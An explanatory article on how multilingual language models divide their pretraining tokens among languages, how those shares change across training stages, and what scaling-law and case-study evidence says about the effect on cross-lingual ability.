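# How language mixtures change across the pretraining of multilingual language models, and what the schedule does to cross-lingual ability

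## What is a language mixture, and what is a training stage?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which a training program gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming text. The network predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers also measure training data in tokens, and large pretraining runs now use trillions of them.

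A language mixture is the way a model's training tokens are divided among languages, and the percentage that comes from one language is that language's share. The simplest policy is a static mixture, in which the shares stay the same throughout training. Many developers now change the shares partway through, often raising those of under-represented languages near the end, which is known as late up-weighting. It is hard to tell from a finished model whether this helps the smaller languages and how much it harms the larger ones, because the amount of text in a language, the quality of that text and when the model sees it often change together.

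### An unequal supply

The web holds far more text in some languages than in others, which makes it harder for developers to choose a mixture. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) used five languages from mC4, a public corpus of web text. English had 13,396 billion characters, Hindi 75 billion, Swahili 4.1 billion, Gujarati 3.6 billion and Scottish Gaelic 0.8 billion, so English had 16,745 times as much text as Gaelic. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger gap in mC4, with over 92,000 times as much text in English as in Yoruba.

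These counts probably overstate how much text there is in the small languages, because the software that assigns each web page to a language makes mistakes. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labeled as Marathi in one version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while half were in other languages.

Developers who sample text in proportion to what is available after filtering get the natural distribution. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculates that this would make English 94.3% of a mixture of eleven languages for South-East Asia. A language is called high-resource if it has abundant text relative to the training budget, and low-resource if it has little. The line between the two depends on the size of the training run and of the model. Choi and colleagues, for example, did not count Hindi as low-resource in their experiments, though English had almost 180 times as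 much text.

The amount of text in a given share of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers use more tokens per word in some languages than in others. In *EuroLLM-9B*, a report on a model for the European Union's 24 official languages and eleven others, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3's tokenizer used fewer tokens per word than theirs in English but more in most of the other languages they compared. The same 5% share can therefore represent noticeably less text in one model than in another.

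### Temperature sampling

The usual way to depart from the natural distribution is a rule called temperature sampling, which has one adjustable number. Let p_i be the fraction of the available text that is in language i. Raise it to a power a, the sampling exponent, then divide by the sum of the same quantity over all n languages so that the shares add up to one:

share of language i = p_i^a / (p_1^a + p_2^a + … + p_n^a)

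An exponent of 1 keeps the natural distribution, and an exponent of 0 gives every language an equal share. Values in between shrink the gaps between the languages' shares without changing their order. Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens available.

| Sampling exponent | 900 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
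| 0.3 | 56.8% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Moving from 1 to 0.3 reduces the largest language's share by a little over a third and multiplies the smallest language's share by almost fifteen. In a run of one trillion tokens, 147 billion would then have to come from the smallest language's stock of 10 billion, which means repeating every document about fifteen times.

The ratio of any two languages' shares equals the ratio of their supplies raised to the exponent. An exponent of 0.3 reduces the 16,745-fold gap between English and Gaelic to about 18.5-fold.

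Papers write the adjustable number in two ways, and confusing them can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. According to *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022), the developers of mBERT, an early multilingual model, introduced the rule with the exponent written directly. Later researchers redefined the exponent as 1 divided by a "temperature", so a higher temperature means a lower exponent and a flatter mixture. Chung and colleagues list temperatures of 1.43 for mBERT, 2 for its contemporary XLM, and 3.33 for the later models XLM-R and mT5, which correspond to exponents of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

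*MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) also gives the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for its model's successive training stages, but labels them with the symbol that other papers use for temperature. They must be exponents, since the paper describes the mixture as growing more uniform. A temperature of 0.3 would mean an exponent of 3.33, which would give the largest language in the example above more than 99.9% of the tokens. Exponents are safer for comparing models because 1 always means natural proportions and 0 always means equal shares.

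### The learning rate, and the stages laid over it

Pretraining proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, calculates which small changes to the parameters would have improved its predictions, and makes those changes. The learning rate sets how large the changes are, and it varies over the run according to a schedule.

One common learning-rate schedule has three phases. The rate climbs from zero to a peak (warm-up), stays there for most of the run (the plateau), and falls to zero or near it at the end (the decay, also called annealing or cooldown). Papers call this warmup-stable-decay, or a trapezoid schedule after its shape. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the standard reasons for the phases: warm-up avoids the instability that large early updates cause, most of the learning happens during the plateau,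 and the decay lets the model settle. The main alternative is a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve after warm-up, with no plateau. *EuroLLM* (2024) reports that the trapezoid beat the cosine by a point or less on two multilingual benchmarks in tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The trapezoid run also introduced higher-quality data during its decay, so the learning rate may not account for all of the improvement.

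A training stage is a stretch of pretraining with one fixed data mixture. Developers sometimes change the mixture when the learning rate changes direction, but they don't have to.

Martins and colleagues matched EuroLLM-9B's mixture changes closely to its learning-rate schedule. The first stage covers warm-up and plateau and takes about 3.6 trillion tokens. In the second, of roughly 400 billion tokens, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak and the English share drops from 50% to 32.5%. A third stage of about 40 billion tokens, with another mixture, takes the rate down to zero. mmBERT's mixture first changed in the middle of the plateau, after 2.3 trillion tokens, and changed again at the start of a decay lasting 100 billion. Llama 3's mixture followed the schedule even less closely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes raising the percentage of non-English data during the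 main run, while the learning rate was already falling along a cosine curve.

When the data mixture changes during the learning-rate decay, it is hard to tell from a loss curve which of the two caused an improvement. Loss, the standard measure of prediction error, falls quickly during the decay even if the data stay the same. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows a warmup-stable-decay run lagging behind a cosine run for most of training, then catching up quickly at the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers also tend to save their best text for this phase. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss during the decay to the extra high-quality data added then. The data may explain part of the drop, but the falling learning rate would have produced some of it anyway. The same problem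 arises when a language's share rises in the annealing stage, because its text arrives in greater quantity, later, under a shrinking learning rate, and often after stricter filtering.

### Transfer, interference and the curse of multilinguality

Choosing each language's share is complicated because training on one language can change a model's ability in another. Training on Spanish, for example, can improve a model's Catalan, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. The opposite effect, in which training on one language makes a model worse at another, is called interference. Both can happen at once, so experiments usually measure their net effect.

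Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, express that balance as a score. They train one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language alone and record its loss. They then train a second model on half target-language tokens and half tokens from another language, and count how many tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If the other language neither helps nor hurts, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, because only half of its text is in the target language, and the score is 0. Reaching that loss in 63 billion tokens would score +0.5, and needing 105 billion would score −0.5.

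The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so on this measure interference was the more common result, and it was weaker between languages with a shared script. Across all pairs, whether language A helped language B barely predicted whether B helped A. Longpre and colleagues ran the full procedure for 80 pairs and estimated the remaining scores from other training signals, so any single pair's score is less certain than the averages. *Interference Matrix* (2025) measured interference among 83 languages in small two-language models and found that the shortcuts earlier researchers had used to approximate it were unreliable, which is a reason to prefer direct measurement where it exists.

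The "curse of multilinguality" is the decline in performance when interference between languages outweighs transfer as more languages are added. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues coined the term in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R. They kept model size fixed and raised the number of languages from 7 to 100. Going from 7 to 15 helped, especially for low-resource languages. After that, performance fell for every language, and average accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ended at 67.7%, down from 71.8% with 7 languages. They attributed the decline to limited capacity, since a fixed number of parameters has to serve more languages. Widening the network brought a 30-language model up to the level of the 7-language one, though a wider 100-language model still lagged. Later experiments with larger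 models have found the curse mild or traced it to causes other than the number of languages.

### How researchers measure the effects

The most direct measure is validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text in a given language that developers kept out of training. Unlike any benchmark, it is available for every language in the mixture. It works well for following one model over time or comparing two models with the same tokenizer on the same text. However, faults in the corpus also affect the measure. If half of a "Marathi" collection isn't Marathi, held-out text from it would be a poor test of Marathi.

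Models with nearly equal loss can also differ in ability. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same amount of English plus 25 other languages. The first used the natural distribution among those other languages, and the second used an exponent of 0.3. Their English losses were nearly equal, at 2.678 and 2.675, but the first model averaged 50.1% on English benchmarks and the second 43.2%.

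Loss averaged over tokens is not suitable for comparing models with different tokenizers, because it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Per-character perplexity avoids this problem. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) calculates it by summing the loss over all the tokens in a text, dividing by the number of characters, and taking the exponential. Lower values are better. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) uses it to compare a European model with three rivals, which is reasonable because each comparison uses the same text.

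Scores per character are misleading for comparing languages. Chinese fits more meaning into a character than English does, so its score looks worse for reasons unrelated to the model. *Apples to Apples* (2026) tested this on 50 small single-language models covering ten languages, using translations of the same content. Scores per character and per byte largely tracked the length of the text. Total loss over a whole sentence and its translations showed no significant link to length, and the paper recommends using it to compare languages.

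*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests reading comprehension with 900 four-choice questions, written in English and translated by human experts for a total of 122 language variants. Every variant has the same questions, so scores are comparable across languages, and guessing earns 25%. The questions are designed to require no outside knowledge, so Belebele doesn't measure whether a model has learned facts in a language, and multiple choice reveals little about how well it writes. With 900 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which can hide a small effect of the mixture.

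Multilingual versions of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across many subjects, test knowledge, but they also carry over the assumptions of the original English exam. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) set out to address this bias. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports its scores for each language, which is useful because averages across languages can hide a large gain or loss in a small language.

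Many other non-English tests are weaker. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tried 197 candidate tests in nine languages and kept the 84 they found informative early in training. The faults they describe include machine translation and questions so hard that models score at chance. The choice of test can also determine whether a training stage appears to help or hurt. In EuroLLM-9B's last stage, scores rose steeply on MMLU and the science test ARC Challenge but slipped on Hellaswag, a test of everyday common sense. Martins and colleagues attribute this decline to the larger share of code and mathematics in that stage.

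Zero-shot transfer comes closest to measuring cross-lingual ability directly. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a task using only English examples, then test it on the same task in other languages. Conneau and colleagues did this with XNLI, which covers 15 languages. A high score suggests that what the model learned in English carries over, but it also depends on how well the model learned the task in English. Chung and colleagues avoided such tests when choosing their main benchmarks because they didn't want English to play a special role in any of them. This objection is especially strong for a schedule that moves tokens from English to smaller languages, because the score could fall if the model became worse at the English task, even while it improved in the smaller languages.

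## How do developers decide each language's share?

In temperature sampling, a single exponent sets both the balance among the large languages and how often the run repeats the text of the small ones. Chung and colleagues point out that there may be no value that suits both. They calculate that with an exponent of 0.3 and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model would train on the text of the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times, while English would still get 3.4 times as many tokens as Chinese. The alternatives range from another simple rule to formulas that researchers fit to dozens of small training runs. One method also changes the shares during training.

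### Equal budgets with a cap on repetition

UniMax, the rule that Chung and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates the two jobs. The developer picks a total budget and a maximum number of epochs for any language, then works through four steps:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Starting with the smallest, divide the remaining budget equally among the languages that do not yet have an allocation.
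3. If the equal portion would take the language past the maximum number of epochs, give it only that maximum. Otherwise give it the equal portion.
4. Subtract what the language received and move on to the next one.

The three languages in the earlier example have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens. With a budget of one trillion tokens and a cap of four epochs, an equal third would be 333 billion tokens, so the smallest language hits its cap and gets 40 billion. Splitting the remaining 960 billion equally would give the other two 480 billion each, so the middle language also hits its cap, at 360 billion. The largest gets the other 600 billion. The shares are 60%, 36% and 4%, so the smallest language gets far less than the 14.7% it had with an exponent of 0.3. In a run of only 100 billion tokens, no language would reach its cap, and each would get a third. UniMax shares therefore depend on the length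 of the run, unlike temperature-sampling shares.

Chung and colleagues compared UniMax against exponents of 1 and 0.3 at three model sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.3, the largest model clearly overfitted Yoruba, and its loss on held-out Yoruba text rose as training repeated the same documents. The smallest model began to overfit only in a longer run, after about 300,000 steps. Earlier researchers had chosen their exponents using smaller models or shorter runs, so they may have missed the problem.

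UniMax also had the best average at every size on TyDi QA, a question-answering test that native speakers wrote separately in each language, though the margins were small. In the longer run it averaged 83.1, against 82.8 for an exponent of 0.3 and 81.2 for the natural distribution. English made up 47.7% of training under the natural distribution and about 1% under UniMax, yet the natural distribution did only about 1% better in English. Chung and colleagues attribute the small gap to transfer from the other languages. They had also fine-tuned every model on TyDi QA examples in all the languages before testing, which probably narrowed the gap.

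The choice of cap made little difference in the tests, where models trained with caps of one, five and ten epochs scored 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. In a very long run, though, a cap of one epoch would leave the smallest languages with almost no share of the training data.

Longpre and colleagues used an adapted version of UniMax to train models on 420 languages. They gave English 5% of the tokens, fifty other languages 1.42% each, and Yoruba 0.06%. The original UniMax rule would have given English the same share as those fifty, so the researchers still made some adjustment by hand. UniMax requires negligible computation, but it ignores how much a language gains from extra text and which languages help each other.

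### A power law for language families

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, added language shares to the formula. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan, the last containing only Chinese. For each family i they fitted

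loss of family i = (E_i + A_i / N^α_i + B_i / D^β_i) × p_i^(−γ_i)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens across all languages, and p_i is the family's share. The part in parentheses is the loss the model would reach if all its text came from that family. It is the sum of a minimum loss that no model can go below, a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited data. The last factor raises the loss as the family's share falls, and the exponent γ_i sets how steeply.

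In models with 397 million parameters, the exponent γ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic. Halving a family's share would therefore raise its loss by about 5% for Germanic and 9.5% for Indic. The exponents barely changed when He and colleagues varied the model size or the amount of data, so a developer can save compute by estimating them on small models.

The best mixture then minimises a weighted sum of the families' losses. Because the exponents are small, each family's best share is roughly proportional to the product of its weight, its loss when trained alone, and its γ.

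Developers choose each language's weight, and the choice matters a great deal. The table gives the shares that He and colleagues compared in models with 85 million parameters.

| Method | Romance | Slavic | Indic | Germanic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to tokens, with English capped | 26.5% | 24.5% | 7.9% | 28.1% | 13.0% |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 23.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 24.3% | 16.5% |
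| Law, plain sum of losses | 24.6% | 18.0% | 12.4% | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| Law, each loss relative to training on that family alone | 16.6% | 18.9% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 22.0% |

The Indic share more than doubles between the last two rows, although both use the same law and data. Indic text has a low loss per token, which He and colleagues attribute to uneven coverage in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so reducing that loss hardly changes a plain sum of the losses. Dividing each family's loss by the loss the model would reach if trained on that family alone corrects for this. A developer can't use a fitted law to choose between the two sums, because the choice depends on which languages they want to serve.

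The gains over simpler rules were modest. The relative losses of the five families added up to 5.895 with the law's shares, 5.912 with equal shares and 6.017 with shares proportional to tokens. Equal shares achieved most of the improvement over proportional shares without any fitting. When He and colleagues reused the method at 1.2 billion parameters, the law's shares again gave a slightly lower total than equal shares, 5.904 against 5.946.

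### The independence assumption and its tests

The formula contains only the family's own share. If Romance languages make up 20% of the mixture, the predicted Romance loss is the same whether the other 80% is mostly German or mostly Russian. Without this assumption, He and colleagues would have had to sample far more mixtures than they could train.

To test whether a language family's loss depends only on its own share of the data, they trained models on Romance, Germanic and Slavic text. They kept the Romance share at 20% or 50% and varied how the other two families split the remainder. The Romance loss did not noticeably change with the split, and three further combinations of families gave the same result. As a counter-test, they split the Indic languages between two groups, and the first group's loss fell as the second group's share rose. A group's loss thus seemed to be independent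 of how the rest of the data was split when the groups were separate families, but not when they contained related languages.

These tests cover less than the assumption does, because they swap one outside family for another while keeping the total amount of outside text fixed. If German and Russian help Spanish about equally, swapping them would leave the Spanish loss unchanged even though both are helping. The fixed family also always had at least 20% of the tokens, so the tests don't cover languages with small shares. The "Indic" group also isn't a single language family, since linguists place four of its eight languages (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam) in the separate Dravidian family.

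The law also doesn't specify how to divide a family's share among its languages. He and colleagues did this with an exponent of 0.5 and capped English at half of the Germanic text. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) criticises the law for leaving this division unspecified and for ruling out transfer between families.

### Adding transfer between particular languages

Longpre and colleagues drop the family grouping. Their law, ATLAS, predicts the loss of a single target language from the size of the model and an "effective" amount of data:

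effective data = target-language tokens + (τ_1 × tokens in language 1 + τ_2 × tokens in language 2 + …) + τ_other × all remaining tokens

Each τ is a fitted weight for how much a token in another language is worth to the target language. Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in their training mixtures, and one shared weight to all the others. They also discount repeated text, which counts in full during its first epoch and adds less with each further epoch, up to a ceiling.

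The starting values for the weights came from the transfer scores. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Cutting a large language's share could therefore reduce how much it helps the smaller languages.

In a separate fit, Longpre and colleagues estimated how much model size and training text must grow to add languages without reducing performance in any of them, if all have equal shares. Serving four times as many languages would need a model about 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would have 32% less text, with transfer from the other languages compensating for the reduction.

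Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, tested the independence assumption more directly. They trained models on Spanish, German, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, kept Arabic at 10% of the tokens, and raised one of the other four languages to 60%. Arabic performance varied substantially with which language they raised.

Their method, CLIMB, expresses such effects as an effective share. Suppose that Arabic makes up 10% of a 100-billion-token run, or 10 billion tokens, and that a model trained only on Arabic would need 14 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The effective share of Arabic is then 14%, and the extra four points come from the other languages. Guo and colleagues measured effective shares in more than 300 training runs and fitted them with

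effective share of i = p_i + (sum over the other languages j of t_ji × p_j) × (1 − e^(−η_i × p_i))

The number t_ji is the strength of transfer from language j to language i, and it is negative when j interferes with i. The last factor is close to zero when a language has almost no text of its own, so in this formula other languages can help only after the model has started to learn the language from its own text. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of partner languages matters mainly when a language's own share is small, and that transfer weakens as the total budget grows. This may partly explain why Longpre and colleagues, who measured transfer at a 50% share, found interference more often than help.

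To choose a mixture, CLIMB first finds the proportions of effective shares at which extra data would lower every language's loss equally. It then searches for real shares that come close to those proportions while making the total effective share as large as possible. The fitting takes six training runs per language, so a 16-language mixture needs 96.

### How far the findings conflict

In the five-language experiment, rearranging the other four languages changed the Arabic loss. This contradicts the family law, which predicts no change because none of those languages belongs to the same family as Arabic. But Arabic had only 10% of the tokens, half the smallest share that He and colleagues tested, and Guo and colleagues found that the effect of partner languages fades as a language's own share grows. Treating families as independent may therefore be a fair approximation for a large family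 but a poor one for a small language, which is the case that matters most for late up-weighting.

Both groups of critics also measured how well the family law predicts loss, using R², the fraction of the variation in loss that a formula explains, where 1 is perfect. On mixtures unlike those used for fitting, Longpre and colleagues report an R² of 0.64 for a formula that uses only the target language's data, 0.70 for the family law and 0.82 for ATLAS. ATLAS's R² fell to 0.66 when they removed its weights for particular languages, so it helps to know which other languages are in the mixture. In Guo and colleagues' 16-language models, R² was 0.77 for a formula without transfer, 0.84 for the family law and 0.98 for CLIMB. These results suggest that the family law predicts loss better than a formula that ignores transfer, but misses a good part of transfer's effect.

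It did much worse when Longpre and colleagues held out their largest models, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Its R² was −0.65, against 0.89 for ATLAS. This is a more serious weakness, because such a law is meant for planning large runs from small ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, using the shares each method recommended. CLIMB's mixture beat equal shares on 13 of 14 benchmarks, usually by three points or less, while the family law's mixture lost to equal shares on 13 of the 14. Evidently, a fitted formula that leaves out something important can do worse than no formula. All 16 languages in this comparison have plenty of web text, and CLIMB does not account for repeated data, so the result is weak evidence about languages with little text, like Yoruba. ATLAS does account for repetition, but Longpre and colleagues present it as a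 way to predict loss, and a developer would still have to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

### Shares that change with the model's progress

All of these methods fix the shares before training starts. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, recompute them as the model learns. Their method keeps two sets of weights: one over the source languages that the model trains on, and one over the target languages that the developer wants to improve. Every 100 steps it updates both:

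1. For each target, estimate how fast its loss is falling, relative to its current level.
2. Raise the weights of the targets that are improving most slowly.
3. For each source language, calculate the change to the parameters that training on it would produce, and check how closely that change matches what the slow targets need.
4. Raise the shares of the sources that match best, and train on the new mixture until the next update.

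The update in the last step multiplies each source's old share by an exponential:

new share of source k ∝ old share of k × exp(c × learning rate × match between k and the slow targets)

where c is a constant. Fan and colleagues estimate that in one of their English experiments, with seven sources and six targets, the updates added about 15% to the gradient calculations.

Fan and colleagues tested GRAPE on Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text. The six source languages were English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian, and the eight targets were Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian. The model never trained on the targets, and GRAPE used samples of them only to decide the shares. On all eight, GRAPE reached a lower loss than both equal shares and DoGE, an earlier method that gives every target the same weight. They reported a learning speed-up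 of 60% or more.

Two methods that choose a fixed mixture in advance had more uneven results. RegMix, which extrapolates from hundreds of tiny models, improved performance in Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but reduced it in Dutch and Danish. CRISP, which picks sources whose text resembles the targets, improved performance only in Turkish.

Most of the changes in the shares make linguistic sense. Early on, GRAPE gave priority to Ukrainian and Romanian, and the shares of Russian and Italian rose. Later, Polish kept a high weight and Russian a high share. Turkish, which has no close relative among the sources, lagged throughout, and GRAPE responded by raising the shares of German and French. Fan and colleagues speculate that similar syntax may be the reason.

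The experiment doesn't show whether changing the shares over time helped or whether GRAPE simply found a better average mixture. Testing this would require training another model with GRAPE's average shares fixed from the start, which none of the methods in the Wikipedia comparison did. The set-up also differs from the usual case, in which a developer has some text in the smaller languages and is deciding how much of it to use and when. Portuguese, Polish and Dutch are "low-resource" here only because Fan and colleagues left them out of training.

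GRAPE also can't directly replace a hand-set annealing stage. Its update formula includes the learning rate, so when the rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the same match changes the shares only about a tenth as much. Other things being equal, GRAPE would therefore change the mixture least during annealing, when many developers make their largest changes.

### Amounts without a timetable

Apart from GRAPE, these methods find one static mixture. ATLAS gives a Swahili token the same value whether it appears on the first day of training or the last, and the family law and CLIMB also work with shares of the whole run. All three would therefore predict the same loss if a developer moved half of a language's text into the annealing stage without changing the total.

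Guo and colleagues found that the best shares depend on the training budget. In short runs, simpler or less-resourced languages got larger shares, and in longer runs the balance moved towards languages they describe as more complex and diverse. Each run used a static mixture, so the comparison doesn't show that a single run should start with more of the simpler or less-resourced languages and shift to the others later. Predicting the effect of timing takes a scaling law with separate terms for each stage of training.

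## How do released models change the mixture from one stage to the next?

Developers have mostly set their schedules by judgement and small trial runs. In an early example, PolyLM, released in 2023, Alibaba raised the non-English share from 30% in the first stage of pretraining to 60% in the last. Several later models for many languages also use a larger share of the smaller languages near the end, but some models built around one language use less of that language in the last stage.

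### EuroLLM: more languages, then more mathematics

Martins and colleagues gave English half of the tokens in EuroLLM-9B's first stage because most of the available web text and high-quality text was in English. Code and mathematics got 5%. The other 34 languages shared the remaining 45% in proportion to how much text each had left after filtering.

In the 400-billion-token second stage, the developers cut English to 32.5% to make the model more multilingual. They also raised code and mathematics slightly, to 7%, which left 60.5% for the other languages. In the last 40 billion tokens, they raised code and mathematics to 23% to improve reasoning. English stayed at 32.5%, so the other languages fell to 44.5%, just below their starting share.

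These changes hardly affected how much text the model saw in each language, because the first stage was so long. The other languages received about 46.5% of the tokens over the whole run, compared with 45% if their share had stayed the same. If the second stage made a large difference to those languages, it must be mostly because of when the model saw the text or what kind of text it was.

For the second stage, Martins and colleagues raised the minimum educational score for English web pages from 2 to 3 and began filtering pages in the other languages with a similar classifier. They also added synthetic textbooks and whole documents paired with their translations. In the last stage, they included machine translations of those textbooks into eight languages. They report especially large gains in average benchmark scores across 11 EU languages during the second stage, but the language shares,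 text quality and learning rate all changed at the same time.

The larger model in *EuroLLM-22B* has the same three stages and about the same budget. Its developers sorted the non-English web text into three tiers by educational score and kept the best tier for the end, so a smaller language's web text improved at each new stage, whatever happened to its share of the mixture. For English, they used the best pages of their main web corpus from the start. In the last stage, they also extended the context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and added 60 billion tokens of books and code.

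Even when the combined share of "other languages" rises, the smallest ones can still get very little. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, roughly 27% of EuroLLM's training text is in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and 14% is in large world languages such as Chinese and Russian. All the remaining European languages together make up about 9%.

### TildeOpen: near-equal shares at both ends

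Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built TildeOpen to serve those remaining languages better. The model has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens in three stages:

1. For the first 150 billion tokens (7.5% of training), the languages had near-equal shares.
2. For the next 1.35 trillion (67.5%), the shares were closer to the natural distribution.
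3. For the last 500 billion (25%), the shares were near-equal again.

The developers would have preferred equal shares throughout, but they had too little text in the smaller languages. They had 397 billion tokens of English and only 9.8 billion of Latvian. Repeating the text of the smaller languages up to about 2.5 times brought Latvian to only 22.9 billion. The long middle stage made use of the abundant text in the large languages, while the stages before and after it balanced the languages.

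Even in the stages at the start and end of training, the shares can't have been exactly equal. Splitting the 650 billion tokens of those two stages evenly among 34 languages would require about 19 billion tokens per language, or somewhat less if code and mathematics were included. Icelandic had 3.9 billion tokens in the entire run, including repeats, and Irish had 0.6 billion. Mid-sized languages such as Estonian, Lithuanian and Slovak, with about 26 billion tokens each, could benefit fully from the equal stages.

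TildeOpen performed well, especially in the quality of its language. In the developers' tests, its per-character perplexity was 1.5% to 13.8% lower than that of EuroLLM-22B, the Spanish-led ALIA-40B and Google's Gemma 2 27B in every group of languages. The table gives its scores on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | TildeOpen | EuroLLM-22B | ALIA-40B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 99.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
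| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 84.7% | 82.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ARC, translated (science questions) | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| MMLU, translated (exam-style knowledge) | 59.9% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |
| Exams (national exams in the original languages) | 66.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 71.2% |

TildeOpen scored highest on the grammar and reading tests. On the translated knowledge tests, it was level with the other two European models, which had trained on two to three times as many tokens. Gemma 2 scored well above all three on those knowledge tests.

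Human readers found larger differences. For Latvian and for Estonian, two professional editors marked the mistakes in a few thousand words from each model. In Latvian, TildeOpen made less than one mistake per 100 words, EuroLLM about three and Gemma 2 almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen's error rate was a little over half of EuroLLM's and less than a third of Gemma 2's. The samples were small and covered only two languages, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

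The developers also fine-tuned TildeOpen and EuroLLM-22B on the same translation examples and compared them on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. TildeOpen averaged 0.834 to EuroLLM's 0.825 and scored higher for all six source languages tested. Differences in fine-tuning therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in pretraining could.

*TildeOpen LLM* credits the perplexity and grammar results to the way the developers sampled the languages. No experiment tests this, however. The developers write that the cost of training ruled out meaningful ablations, which are comparison runs that change one ingredient at a time. TildeOpen differed from its rivals in several other ways that could explain its lead:

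- English supplied about 20% of its tokens, against nearly half in EuroLLM-9B.
- Its tokenizer splits the same content into a similar number of tokens in each of 17 priority languages.
- Its developers filtered the web text themselves, removing sources with low-quality machine translation.

The pattern of TildeOpen's gains doesn't show whether balanced sampling was responsible either. Its gains over ALIA were largest in the Baltic languages and smallest in the West Germanic ones, as would be expected if it were. But its largest gains over EuroLLM were in the Romance languages, most of which have plenty of text.

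### Marco-MoE: new languages at a low learning rate

*Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much steeper schedule. Its models are mixtures of experts, networks that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The larger one uses 0.86 billion of its 17.3 billion parameters at a time. The team at Alibaba started from an existing small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than from random parameters. They expanded it and then trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens in four stages.

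The first 2.4 trillion tokens combined English, reasoning and instruction data with text in 19 other languages. For the next 1.7 trillion, the team added reasoning data and Chinese and cut English web text. Over the following 500 billion, it added nine more languages, including Bengali, Urdu, Kazakh and Nepali, and raised the share of languages with a medium supply of text. The last 500 billion consisted mostly of translated and synthetic material in all the languages, along with web pages chosen for their cultural content.

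The non-English datasets in the published mixture add up to about 30%, 30%, 62.5% and 87.5% in successive stages. The total stayed the same in the second stage, but the balance between languages shifted. The main Chinese corpus's share more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.7%, while the combined share of the other non-English datasets fell from 23.3% to 15.3%.

The table sets these shares beside the larger model's average benchmark scores at the end of each stage.

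| Stage just finished | Non-English share | English score | General multilingual score | Cultural and regional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 30% | 59.4 | 40.6 | 54.0 |
| Second | About 30% | 63.5 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| Third | 62.5% | 63.7 | 50.3 | 63.2 |
| Fourth | 87.5% | 63.7 | 52.1 | 65.0 |

General multilingual scores rose by 5.7 points in the second stage, though most of the smaller languages had lost share. They rose by 5.8 points in the last two stages combined, when the non-English share went from 30% to 87.5%. During the second stage, the learning rate fell from its peak to about 2% of that value, and Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the stage's gain to this drop. Without the later stages, they could easily have mistaken that gain for the effect of a better mixture.

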